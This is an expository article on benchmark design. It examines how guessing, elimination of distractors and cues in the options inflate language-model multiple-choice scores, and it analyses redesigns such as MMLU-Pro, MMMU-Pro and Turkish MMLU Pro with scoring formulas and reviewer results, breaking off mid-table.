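# Converting multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks into less guessable formats

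## How guessing and elimination raise a multiple-choice score

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress across generations. Each multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question text; a key, the option recorded as correct; and one or more distractors, the options recorded as wrong. The model picks one option, and its score is the share of items on which it picks the key. A yes/no question is the smallest case, with two possible answers. This format lets a model earn points without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers have proposed several redesigns to remove those points: longer lists of options, a "none of the above" option, items with several correct options, yes/no questions graded in groups, questions without any options, and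 options held back until the model has reasoned.

Fixed options are popular because they make grading easy. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that most questions have many correct answers once paraphrases count, and nobody can list them all for a program to check against. With multiple choice, the program only has to compare a letter with the key. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, trace the practice to MCTest, a 2013 collection of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, came later. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 40.0% used at least some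 multiple choice and 18.5% used only multiple choice. Users rarely ask questions this way. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared chatbot conversations in which multiple-choice-style queries made up 7.2% of the tasks.

A test taker who lacks the tested ability can guess blindly by picking an option at random. One who knows a little can eliminate some distractors and choose among the remaining options. Sometimes the options also reveal the key, because the right ones differ from the wrong ones in some regular way unrelated to the stem. The expected gain in score can be calculated exactly only for blind guessing.

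### Blind guessing

Suppose that a test taker knows a share p of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on all the other items. The known items contribute p to the score. The rest make up a share 1 − p, and a guess succeeds on one in k of them, so the expected accuracy a is

a = p + (1 − p)/k

Solving for p gives the guess-adjusted score:

p = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A blind guesser averages 0 on this scale, a perfect test taker gets 1, and anyone who does worse than chance gets a negative score. Raman and colleagues did the reverse calculation, adding the benefit of guessing to free-answer scores. They multiplied a model's accuracy without options by 0.75 and added 0.25, which is the first equation with k = 4.

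If a test taker knows 60% of the answers (p = 0.60) and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is 0.60 + 0.40/4, or 70%, with four options and 0.60 + 0.40/10, or 64%, with ten. Going from four options to ten therefore lowers the expected score by 6 points only because guesses are less likely to be right. A much larger drop needs some other explanation.

| Options (k) | Chance rate | Score if p = 0.60 | Score if p = 0.80 | Gap between the two |
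|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 4 | 25% | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| 10 | 10% | 64% | 82% | 18 points |

Guessing also narrows the gaps between test takers' scores, as the last column of the table shows. Two models that differ by 20 points in what they know differ by only 10 on a yes/no test. Yes/no questions are also the worst case for elimination, because ruling out the only wrong answer is the same as knowing the right one. The adjustment for k = 2 is 2a − 1, so 75% on a yes/no benchmark is equivalent to 62.5% on a four-option benchmark, since both adjust to 50%.

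The adjustment removes the average gain from guessing but not the random variation around it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, a test taker with p = 0.60 would guess on about 79 questions. The number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of nearly 4 questions, or 1.9 points of accuracy, which rescaling increases to 2.6 points. With ten equally plausible options, the standard deviation after rescaling would be 1.5 points, so adding options makes the adjusted score somewhat more precise.

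Several recent benchmarks use the adjustment because their items have different chance rates. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, notes that a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a format where guessing earns 0.5, but is above chance where guessing earns 0.25. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, extends the idea to items with several answer fields. A yes/no field has a guess probability of 1/2, a field with N permitted values has 1/N, and a free-text field has 0. The item's chance rate is the product of these probabilities, so two yes/no fields that must both be right have a chance rate of 1/4, the same as one four-option question.

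*MuseBench* (2026), a test of audiovisual arts understanding, applies the formula to each item, so a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/(k − 1). Some school examinations impose the same penalty, called negative marking, but their examinees know about it and may leave an item blank. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried negative marking on 31 language models, with the option to abstain, and the resulting ranking was close to the ranking by plain accuracy. The GPT models in the sample rarely abstained, and when a model never abstains, the penalty only rescales its accuracy.

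### Elimination, and options that nobody would choose

People seldom guess blindly, and neither do language models. Suppose that on each item it cannot answer, the test taker can at least rule out r distractors. A guess among the remaining k − r options succeeds with probability 1/(k − r), and the expected score becomes

a = p + (1 − p)/(k − r)

A test taker who rules out two of four options guesses correctly half the time. With p = 0.60, the test taker scores 80% instead of 70%, and the guess-adjusted score, which doesn't account for elimination, is 73%.

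If the examiner adds six more options and the test taker can dismiss them all on sight, two options remain as before and the score is still 80%. The adjustment with k = 10 turns that 80% into 78%, which is higher than the adjusted score with k = 4, so the useless options make the same test taker look more knowledgeable. If all six added options are plausible instead, eight options remain and the score falls to 65%. How much guessing helps depends on how many options a test taker who doesn't know the answer would seriously consider, and the number printed is only an upper limit on that.

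*An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) counted how many of the wrong options, or distractors, worked as intended in 514 four-option items from seven nursing tests in Hong Kong. A distractor counted as functioning if at least 5% of examinees chose it and weak examinees chose it more often than strong ones. The items had an average of 1.54 functioning distractors out of three. Only 13.8% of the items had all three, 12.3% had none, and nobody had chosen 10.2% of the distractors. If an examinee who didn't know the answer could dismiss exactly the non-functioning distractors, a guess would succeed on about 46% of such items instead of 25%.

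That 46% is a rough upper figure. Some distractors failed the test because strong examinees chose them too often, and those are hard to eliminate. A distractor can also go unchosen because nearly everybody knows the answer. The threshold also matters a lot. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, a study of 737 five-option items, reports that 68.3% of distractors were chosen by fewer than 5% of examinees, but only 31.5% by fewer than 1%. Still, the pattern is stable. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* reports an average of 1.82 functional distractors out of four, with all four working in 7.1% of 480 items.

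Tarrant and colleagues also rescored their tests without the least popular distractor in each question, randomly reassigning the few people who had chosen it to the other options. The mean score rose from 65.9% to 66.9%. The know-or-guess formula predicts a rise of almost 4 points if all the distractors are equally attractive to people who don't know the answer, so removing the fourth option raised scores by only about a quarter of the predicted amount.

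It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models, since a model may well choose a distractor that no nursing student would pick, and vice versa. Some direct evidence suggests that models differ in how well they eliminate wrong options. In one scheme in *Check The Scoreboard*, the model lists the options to rule out and scores the proportion of distractors it has removed, or nothing if it removes the correct answer. Scoring models this way moved their ranking further from the accuracy ranking than rewording the ordinary prompt did. Llama 3.1 models in particular tended not to eliminate options.

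Whether elimination counts as a fault depends on what the test is for. A doctor who reaches a diagnosis by excluding the alternatives is using medical knowledge, but the doctor has to think of the alternatives first. A multiple-choice benchmark lists them, so it doesn't test that step.

### Regularities among the options, and the choices-only test

A test-taker can answer some items correctly without seeing the stem. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, describe an item that asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. A Gemini model that saw only the options correctly picked the car engine because it was the only one that does not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove,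 the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong.

The procedure in this example is the choices-only test, which removes the question stems from the benchmark and measures how often the model still picks the correct answer. If the options carry no information about which one is correct, accuracy should be near 1/k with k options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), which introduced a prompt of this kind for large language models, uses a slightly stricter baseline, the score from always naming the most frequent answer in the dataset. The two baselines are equal when the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, but they differ by 20 points on a yes/no benchmark where 70% of the answers are "yes".

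Models often beat the baseline from the choices alone, but a high choices-only score does not prove that a model ignores the stem when it has one. A low score does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts either, because a better classifier might find more, as Chandak and colleagues note. Models can also find the key without the stem by using more than surface cues. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts that three models wrote while working on ARC items without stems. Some picked on surface cues such as the messiest number, while others recalled facts about the options, discarded options that were false in themselves, or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases in which it found the key, against 9% of the cases in which it did not. Balepur and colleagues treat these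 texts as soft evidence, since a model's written reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. Even so, choices-only scores seem better suited to flagging suspicious items than to rejecting a whole benchmark.

Raman and colleagues use the guessing formula as a baseline to measure the combined effect of elimination and regularities in the options. They take a model's accuracy on free answers as p, add the gain expected from blind guessing, and subtract the total from its accuracy with options. The remainder is the gain the options provide beyond blind guessing. It can include legitimate help, such as when the options make clear what form of answer the examiner wants.

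### What to ask of a redesign

Redesigning a test can change how hard it is, what it measures, and how reliably its answers can be marked. Difficulty is the easiest of these to observe. Tarrant and colleagues define an item's difficulty as the proportion of examinees who answer it correctly, so a lower value means a harder item. For a benchmark, the equivalent measure is the average accuracy of a stated set of models.

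Construct validity is how far a score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that mathematical reasoning cannot be measured directly the way height can. The evidence for validity is therefore indirect: scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and agree less with scores on tests of something else. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to check how much the answer format affects performance, since a model may fail because of the format rather than the subject.

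Grading reliability is how consistently and correctly a procedure marks the same responses. Multiple choice is generally considered reliable to grade, but errors still occur. In *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) used two programs to extract the chosen options from the same outputs of 22 models, and the older program gave scores 2 to 13 points higher than the strict one. When a model named a wrong letter, the older program could still search for the option with the most similar wording, and it sometimes selected the correct answer.

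A fall in scores directly shows only that a test has become harder. Under the know-or-guess formula, moving from four options to ten lowers every imperfect score and widens the expected gaps between models, but doesn't change their expected order. Scores can also fall because the test has become worse. A new option may be a second correct answer, or the longer list may confuse a model that knows the subject. When Bayram doubled the options on 981 Turkish questions from five to ten, the formula predicted a loss of 0.79 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the actual loss was 10.6. That gap doesn't show whether the new options exposed ignorance or were themselves defensible answers. Telling these apart requires checking which test takers lose points. A good distractor draws weak test takers more than strong ones, and 30.6% of the distractors in the Hong Kong nursing tests failed that check.

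## Ten options instead of four: from MMLU to MMLU-Pro

The best-known benchmark with a lengthened option list is MMLU-Pro, a 2024 revision of MMLU. By then, MMLU no longer distinguished between the leading models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) note in *MMLU-Pro* that GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023 and that most of the strongest models of the following year scored between 86% and 87%. They suspected that three distractors per question left room for shortcuts, that most questions tested recall more than reasoning, and that faulty questions and answer keys limited the highest possible score. Their revision addressed all three problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the resulting drop in scores came from the longer option list.

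### Building the benchmark

Wang and colleagues merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 and gave the questions, 13,937 by their count, to eight open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They dropped every question that more than four models answered correctly, which removed 5,886 questions (42%), with the share ranging from 16% in mathematics to 60% in business. Luck explains few of these removals, because if all eight models guessed independently among four options, five or more would be right on only 2.7% of questions. A question can also be easy for small models because its options reveal the answer, so the filter probably removed some flawed questions along with the simple ones.

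To replace them, the team collected new questions from a website of worked science and engineering problems; from TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem; and from SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. The website's problems came with full solutions but no options, so GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, extracted a short answer from each solution to serve as the key and wrote three distractors. It also wrote three distractors for each TheoremQA question. People then compared the extracted answers with the solutions.

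The next step increased the number of options per question from four to ten. GPT-4-Turbo received the question, the four existing options and the correct answer, and had to write six more options that were plausible but wrong. The prompt included one example, about the structure of the United Nations Security Council. The correct answer was five permanent members with a veto and ten rotating members without one, and several of the added options rearranged these elements, such as five permanent members without a veto and ten rotating members with one. GPT-4-Turbo wrote six of the nine distractors for an MMLU question with ten options, and all nine for a question from the website or TheoremQA.

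GPT-4-Turbo might do unusually well on distractors it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues report that they found no such advantage in their experiments, but they give no figures. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7% on the finished benchmark, below the 72.6% of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o, so any advantage was not enough to give it the top score.

Experts reviewed the result in two phases. First they checked the keys and threw out questions that needed an image, lacked information or did not suit multiple choice. In the second phase Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro looked for "false negatives", meaning supposed distractors that were in fact correct, and experts examined the options it flagged. The review found these problems:

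| Problem | MMLU | Website | SciBench | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 350 | 483 | 11 | 0 |
| False negative options | 1,953 | 293 | 15 | 5 |
| Unsuitable question | 385 | 862 | 15 | 1 |

The number of false negatives is the most useful figure for anyone who wants to lengthen an option list by machine. The 2,266 cases are probably questions rather than single options, since a similar number of questions in the finished benchmark, about 2,050, have fewer than ten options, and these lack three options each on average. If so, nearly a quarter of the 8,051 MMLU questions that survived the filter had at least one "distractor" that was right. Wang and colleagues trace such cases mainly to the generated options.

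Some questions may still have a second correct option. The prompt for this step, printed in the paper's appendix, has Gemini reason through the question and choose one letter, so the extra correct option could easily go unnoticed if Gemini chose the marked answer. However, when experts later reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors, they attributed only 2% to faulty annotation.

The finished MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, of which 6,810 come from MMLU, 4,083 from the website, 598 from TheoremQA and 541 from SciBench. Most questions (83%) have ten options, and the average is 9.47. Because the rest have fewer, random guessing would score closer to 11% than 10%.

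### Why the scores fell

Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The standard procedure gives the model five worked examples and has it write out its reasoning before naming a letter (chain-of-thought). If the scoring program finds no letter in the output, it picks an option at random, so even an unfinished answer has about a 10% chance of being marked correct.

The know-or-guess formula from the previous section predicts how far scores would fall if the only change were from four options to ten. The table compares that prediction with the actual scores, all obtained with chain-of-thought, and shows how many points chain-of-thought added over answering directly.

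| Model | MMLU | Predicted with ten options | MMLU-Pro | Gain from reasoning, MMLU | Gain from reasoning, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 86.4% | 72.6% | +1.5 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.5% | 83.8% | 63.7% | −0.2 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 75.3% | 55.7% | +1.4 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 55.2% | 35.4% | −3.9 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 33.7% | −3.6 | +6.7 |

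Lower odds of guessing correctly account for about 2 of the 16 points that GPT-4o lost, and 7 or 8 of the 27 to 29 points that the two smallest models lost. The filter probably lowered scores more. If GPT-4o answered all the removed questions correctly, its 88.7% on MMLU implies about 80% on the remaining questions, before any options were added. If Llama-3-8B got 90% of the removed questions right, its score would drop from 62.7% to about 43%. Some of Gemma-7B's drop was built into the filter, because Gemma-7B was one of the eight models whose correct answers determined which questions to remove.

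The new questions also lowered scores. In engineering, where 93% of the questions come from the website, GPT-4o scored 55.0%, which Wang and colleagues attribute largely to the long calculations in these problems. GPT-4o did even worse in law, at 51.0%, but every law question comes from MMLU, so the filter and the extra options must be responsible. Wang and colleagues think the added options required models to follow finer legal distinctions.

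MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo grew from 2.2 points on MMLU to 8.9 on MMLU-Pro. Under the guessing formula, going from four options to ten multiplies every gap by only 1.2, so the extra options alone would have raised the lead to 2.6 points. The rest of the increase came from harder questions, better distractors or both.

Wang and colleagues regard the change in the table's last two columns as evidence of a shift from recall to reasoning. Chain-of-thought lowered the scores of three of the five models on MMLU and barely raised the other two, but it helped all five on MMLU-Pro. Without it, GPT-4o would have scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro, 34 points below its direct-answer score on MMLU. The interpretation is reasonable, but the shift has more to do with the questions than with the number of options. The filter removed questions that small models found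 easy, and many of the added questions are calculation problems, which benefit from written steps in any format.

Reasoning with the options in view also lets the model check its work against them. Wang and colleagues report a question about the focal length of a lens in water, where GPT-4o's result matched none of the ten options. It chose the nearest one, 25.2 inches, but the correct answer was 35.2. On another question, about the force on a piston, its result was also not listed, so it recalculated and again reached a wrong answer. Although the model got both questions wrong, a result missing from the options is still a useful warning of an error, whether there are ten options or four.

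Wang and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the prompt affects scores. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points, and by as much as 10.98, while its MMLU-Pro score typically varied by about 2 points and at most 3.74. MMLU-Pro scores are therefore more reliable, but a lower chance rate does not automatically have this effect. If a prompt changes the share of answers a model knows, the resulting change in score is slightly larger with ten options than with four. The experiment does not show which part of the redesign steadied the scores.

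MMLU-Pro's extra room for improvement did not last long. GPT-4o had the best score in mid-2024, at 72.6%. A year later, Chandak and colleagues observed that even models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could seem to have saturated the benchmark, judging by multiple-choice results.

### The same questions with four options and with ten

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of adding options. It builds on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with charts, diagrams or photographs. The team first removed questions that language models could answer without seeing the image. Four models each tried every question ten times, and the team removed a question if at least three of them got it right more than five times. From the rest, the team drew 1,800 questions, 60 in each of 30 subjects.

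Human experts then lengthened the lists from four options to ten. GPT-4o proposed options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and humans reviewed them in two rounds. The experts also dropped another 70 questions that were only weakly linked to the image, leaving 1,730. Yue and colleagues tested models on the same questions with both the original options and the longer lists, whereas the comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro also involves a change of questions.

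All 22 models lost points, from 8.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 15.4 for GPT-4o mini, with an average of about 12. GPT-4o fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. Random picking scores 24.9% on the shorter option lists and 12.8% on the longer ones. From these rates, the know-or-guess formula predicts 59.0% for GPT-4o, so fewer lucky guesses explain a little over half of its loss. They explain 7 of the 15 points GPT-4o mini lost. The smallest Qwen2-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, lost slightly less than the formula predicts, perhaps because it was already close to blind guessing and had few other points to lose.

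The rest of the loss may come from less successful elimination of wrong options, as the designers intended, or from new options that are arguably correct and confusion over the longer list. Human results could help distinguish these causes, but no expert took the longer version. Yue and colleagues instead estimated expert scores, which fall by only 1.3 to 3.2 points, from earlier human answers on MMMU. They drew a random option where an expert had left no detailed solution.

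The order of the models hardly changed. GPT-4o led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one point at first and then trailed it by one point, but differences this small could be chance with 1,730 questions.

These results allow a rough breakdown of GPT-4o's 16-point fall from MMLU to MMLU-Pro. The filter accounts for an estimated 8 points, which might have left GPT-4o at 80%. If the longer lists lower its score by about twice what the guessing formula predicts, as in MMMU-Pro, they would account for some 8 more. These estimates add up to the entire fall and leave nothing for the new engineering problems, which were clearly hard for GPT-4o, so at least one estimate is too high.

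How much chain-of-thought helps seems to depend more on the subject than on the number of options. In MMMU-Pro, which has long option lists in every subject, it raised GPT-4o's score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but by only 1.6 in art and design. This supports the view that chain-of-thought helps on MMLU-Pro mainly because of the content of the questions.

### What a trained classifier finds in the options

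The main objection to MMLU-Pro is that the added options make the key easier to recognise. Chandak and colleagues tested this with a stronger version of the choices-only test, in which they trained a model to find the key among the options instead of just prompting it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on items with the stem removed and the right option labelled. When a benchmark had no separate training set, they trained on a random half of the test items and measured accuracy on the other half. The model therefore had to find patterns that carried over to new items, since memorising individual items would not help.

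The last column of the table converts their results into guess-adjusted scores, taking ten options for the three longer formats.

| Benchmark | Chance rate | Accuracy from options alone | Guess-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

On this measure, MMLU-Pro's options reveal nearly twice as much about the correct answer as MMLU's do. MMMU-Pro's options reveal even more, although the benchmark went through two rounds of human review. The classifier saw neither the question nor the image. SuperGPQA is a larger set of graduate-level questions, assembled with the help of language models.

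TruthfulQA, a benchmark on common misconceptions, shows how hard such cues are to remove. In the first version, a test taker could often find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. To prevent this, TruthfulQA v2 keeps only one wrong option per question, but the classifier still found the correct answer 83% of the time.

Two MMLU-Pro items that the classifier got right suggest cues it may have used. One asks which cell components are missing from bacteria, and the correct answer lists six structures while most of the distractors list three. The other asks for a change in entropy, and the correct answer is 0 with no unit, while nine options are numbers followed by J/K.

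Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. In MMLU-Pro, the key usually comes from an examiner or a textbook solution, while most or all of the distractors come from GPT-4-Turbo, so a classifier could gain a lot by recognising which options a model wrote. If it could spot all six options added to an MMLU question, it would be left with the original four, where the same kind of training yields 39%. The classifier's 41% on MMLU-Pro is about what one would expect if the extra distractors offered almost no protection against it. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and the two benchmarks contain different questions, but it fits the 61% that the classifier reached on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

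The result held only partly when Chandak and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model. DeBERTa reached similar accuracy on MMLU and TruthfulQA v2 but failed to learn the task at all on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The researchers attribute the failure to difficulty handling so many choices.

The experiment shows that some rule can tell keys from distractors better than chance without the stem, but not that any model uses such a rule during an ordinary test. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled answers, while a model taking the test normally gets only a few examples. That model also has the stem, which may make the cues unnecessary. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the same Qwen3-4B without this training, it picked the key from MMLU-Pro's options alone 23% of the time. Adjusted for guessing, that is a score of 14%, compared with 34% after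 training.

### Why untrained models find MMLU-Pro harder to exploit

Raman and colleagues ran the choices-only test on both benchmarks with models they had not trained for it, and let the models reason before answering. After adjustment for guessing, nearly all models without special training in reasoning scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though still 5 to 10% above guessing. The two exceptions were both Mistral models. Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before every answer, also often scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but their MMLU-Pro scores were higher than the other models' MMLU scores.

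The classifier got far more from MMLU-Pro, but that experiment measured something different. An untrained model that sees only the options has to judge which one looks right, perhaps by recalling facts or guessing the question, and six more plausible options make that harder. A trained classifier doesn't need to judge plausibility. If GPT-4-Turbo's distractors tend to share a certain length or phrasing, each added distractor gives the classifier more to learn from, and it can easily discard even a plausible one written in a recognisable style.

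The same thing happened with GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Untrained models identified the right continuation from the options alone less often in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did so more often, 93% of the time compared with 87%. A designer who checks a new benchmark only with untrained models can therefore remove the cues those models use and leave others in place.

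The item samples also differed, which may contribute to the gap. Raman and colleagues removed questions that referred to their options or had incomplete stems, leaving 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. The filter against small models may also have helped MMLU-Pro in their comparison, since it would have removed some items whose original options gave away the correct answer.

The untrained result is more relevant to present scores because it is closer to how people use the benchmark. It suggests that longer lists reduce this kind of exploitation for most models, but not to zero, and less for models that reason well. The trained result points to a risk for later models. A model whose training included many multiple-choice questions with machine-written distractors could learn the same regularities as the classifier, which would raise its MMLU-Pro score without any gain in knowledge.

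### Does the order of the options matter?

A longer list also has more positions for the correct answer, and a model's choice may depend on position. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) moved the correct answer around in five existing benchmarks and tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In each run on MMLU-Pro, the correct answer was in the same position in all the test questions and in the five worked examples before them. Many of the models did best on MMLU-Pro with the published order, and even small shifts in the correct answer's position lowered scores substantially.

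On MMLU-Pro, putting the correct answer in the same position throughout tended to lower scores. This is surprising, because it should help a model that copies the pattern of the examples, and on other tests it did. On questions made of random words, where knowledge is useless and guessing gives 25%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 95% by following the examples. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, one Nvidia model rose from 64% in the published order to an average of 85%.

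Nowak and colleagues also tried a format designed to weaken such effects. They replaced the letters with identical dashes, had the model write out its chosen option in full, and used a small language model to match that text to the list. Over all five benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between orders to a third. But on MMLU-Pro the average variance stayed the same, and many models still did best in the published order, so the letters alone can't be the cause. Some models may have seen the questions in training and partly remembered them in that order, though Nowak and colleagues did not test this.

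*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that MMLU-Pro's correct answers do not favour any letter, whether a question has three options or ten, or any number in between. It also reports that shuffling the options of all 12,032 questions changed many of Qwen3-8B's individual answers but left its accuracy about the same. Nowak and colleagues tested the same model and did find an effect. The two results are compatible if the altered examples caused that effect, because random shuffling does not put every correct answer in the same position.

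The same study does show that a fixed option order can mislead. Its main experiments searched for changes to how a model's layers are run that would turn wrong answers into right ones. Many of these changes stopped working once the options were shuffled, so they had fitted the position of the correct option instead of helping the model solve the question. Tuning a system against MMLU-Pro in its published order carries the same risk.

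Stronger models may be less sensitive to the order of the options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on the American law school entrance exam, which has five options per question, and found no significant change in accuracy after shuffling the options. On a set of 1,037 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98.6% to 98.5%. The frontier models switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5 to 6.2% of the items. Small models did so on 25 to 30%, about equally often in each direction, so their average accuracy stayed about the same but their result on any single item is unreliable.

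## Borrowed options that turn out to be correct: Turkish MMLU Pro

MMLU-Pro's extra options came from a language model, and a trained classifier may have learned to recognise their style. Turkish MMLU Pro, a benchmark from September 2026, takes its extra options from other exam questions. This avoids machine-written wording and makes every added option traceable to its source. But a borrowed distractor is only known to be wrong for its original question. It may be correct for the new one, and a model that picks it then loses a point for a right answer.

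### Where the extra options come from

Bayram started from 279,302 Turkish multiple-choice records with five options each, on subjects ranging from the driving test to theology. An automatic filter removed malformed records, duplicates, questions that seemed to need a missing picture, and questions with options such as "all of the above". Bayram then selected 12,000 of the remaining 232,963 questions, about 207 in each of 58 sections.

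For each question, a program gathered up to 60 similar questions from the same section. These either had the same topic label or had stems with the closest embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. Up to 100 of their options became the candidates, and Gemma 4 26B, an open language model, picked five. Its instructions were to avoid options that would also be correct, and then to prefer options that fitted the topic and the type of answer. It could not edit the options, and it had to pick five even if all the candidates were weak. Finally, the program shuffled the five original and five borrowed options together.

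The pipeline accepted 12,000 of the 12,022 questions it attempted, but this only means that Gemma nearly always returned five valid choices. Gemma later scored 57.5% on the finished benchmark, so it probably wasn't accurate enough in these subjects to detect every question with a second correct answer, although faulty questions may also have lowered its score.

Suppose one question asks for the capital of Turkey and has Trabzon as a distractor, while another asks which city lies on the Black Sea and has Samsun as the correct answer. Adding Trabzon to the second question's options gives it two correct answers. Borrowing from similar questions makes this more likely, because options on the same topic are both more plausible and more often correct.

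The risk is greater with negative stems, which ask for an exception. An unrelated option is usually a second right answer to such a question, rather than just a useless option as it would be on an ordinary one. For example, if a question asks which option is not a mammal and the key is "shark", then "eagle" and "oak" are also correct.

### Five options against ten on the same questions

Turkish MMLU Pro shares 981 questions with TR-MMLU, an earlier benchmark that has only the five original options. Bayram gave both versions to GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting and asked for a single letter. The model answered 919 questions correctly with five options (93.7%) and 815 with ten (83.1%), a fall of 10.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 12.7). With ten options, it missed 115 questions that it had answered correctly with five, and correctly answered 11 that it had missed. On 102 of those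 115 questions it chose a borrowed option, on 11 it chose an original distractor, and on two it gave no valid answer.

The drop in lucky guesses explains little of this fall. The know-or-guess formula gives (0.937 − 0.2)/0.8, or 92.1%, as the share of known answers, and 92.9% as the expected score with ten options. That would be a loss of about 8 questions, but the actual net loss was 104, so more than nine-tenths of the fall has some other cause.

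Less successful elimination could explain part of the drop. Suppose that GPT-6 Astra had narrowed every question it didn't know to two of the original options, and then could not rule out any of the borrowed ones. It would know 87.4% of the answers and score 89.2% with ten options, a fall of 4.5 points. Elimination could explain the full 10.6-point drop only if the model had found many correct answers by ruling out all four original distractors, without knowing the answer itself. The alternative is that some of the borrowed options were correct.

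Bayram's comparison also changed more than the number of options. The shuffle altered the relative order of the original options in 973 of the 981 questions and gave the keyed answer a new letter in 892. The prompts were longer, and the two runs took place a day apart. The effect of adding options is therefore mixed with the effects of these other changes.

Still, reordering seems unlikely to explain most of the loss. If it had made the model err at random, the model would have chosen borrowed options for about 56% of its new wrong answers, since they make up five of the nine wrong options, but it chose them for 90%. The length of the options doesn't explain the loss either. Borrowed options are shorter, averaging 18 characters against 24 for the originals, but accuracy still fell by 9.3 points on 151 questions where the average lengths were within 10% of each other.

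### Questions that ask for an exception

Bayram used a keyword rule to flag question stems with Turkish forms meaning "not", "wrong" or "except". The rule flagged about a quarter of the shared questions, and these account for 61 of the 104 net losses. The table also lists the loss that the know-or-guess formula predicts for each group.

| | Flagged as negative | Other stems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
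| Questions | 250 | 731 | 981 |
| Accuracy with five options | 88.4% | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy with ten options | 64.0% | 89.6% | 83.1% |
| Actual fall | 24.4 points | 5.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Predicted fall | 1.5 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Correct answers lost | 66 | 49 | 115 |
| Lost to a borrowed option | 64 | 38 | 102 |

The difference between the groups would be expected if many borrowed options were second correct answers. Shuffling alone would be unlikely to affect negative questions four times as much. Negative questions also aren't much harder for GPT-6 Astra in general, since its accuracy across all of TR-MMLU was only 1.2 points lower on them than on other questions. Across all of Turkish MMLU Pro, the gap was 25.3 points, and four smaller models showed gaps of 21 to 32 points.

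Bayram chose this split after looking at the responses, so the result is exploratory. The split also doesn't explain the 5.9-point fall on the other stems, which is ten times the predicted loss and could come from harder distractors, ambiguous options like Trabzon, or both.

### What two reviewers found

A model's choice of a borrowed option doesn't show that the option is correct, so Bayram had two people check a sample of 200 questions. Both were native Turkish speakers with university degrees, but neither was a subject expert. Their final records differ considerably.

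| Judgment | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the key is correct | 152 | 119 |
| Several options are correct | 47 | 31 |
| Only one option is correct, and it isn't the key | 1 | 25 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 25 |

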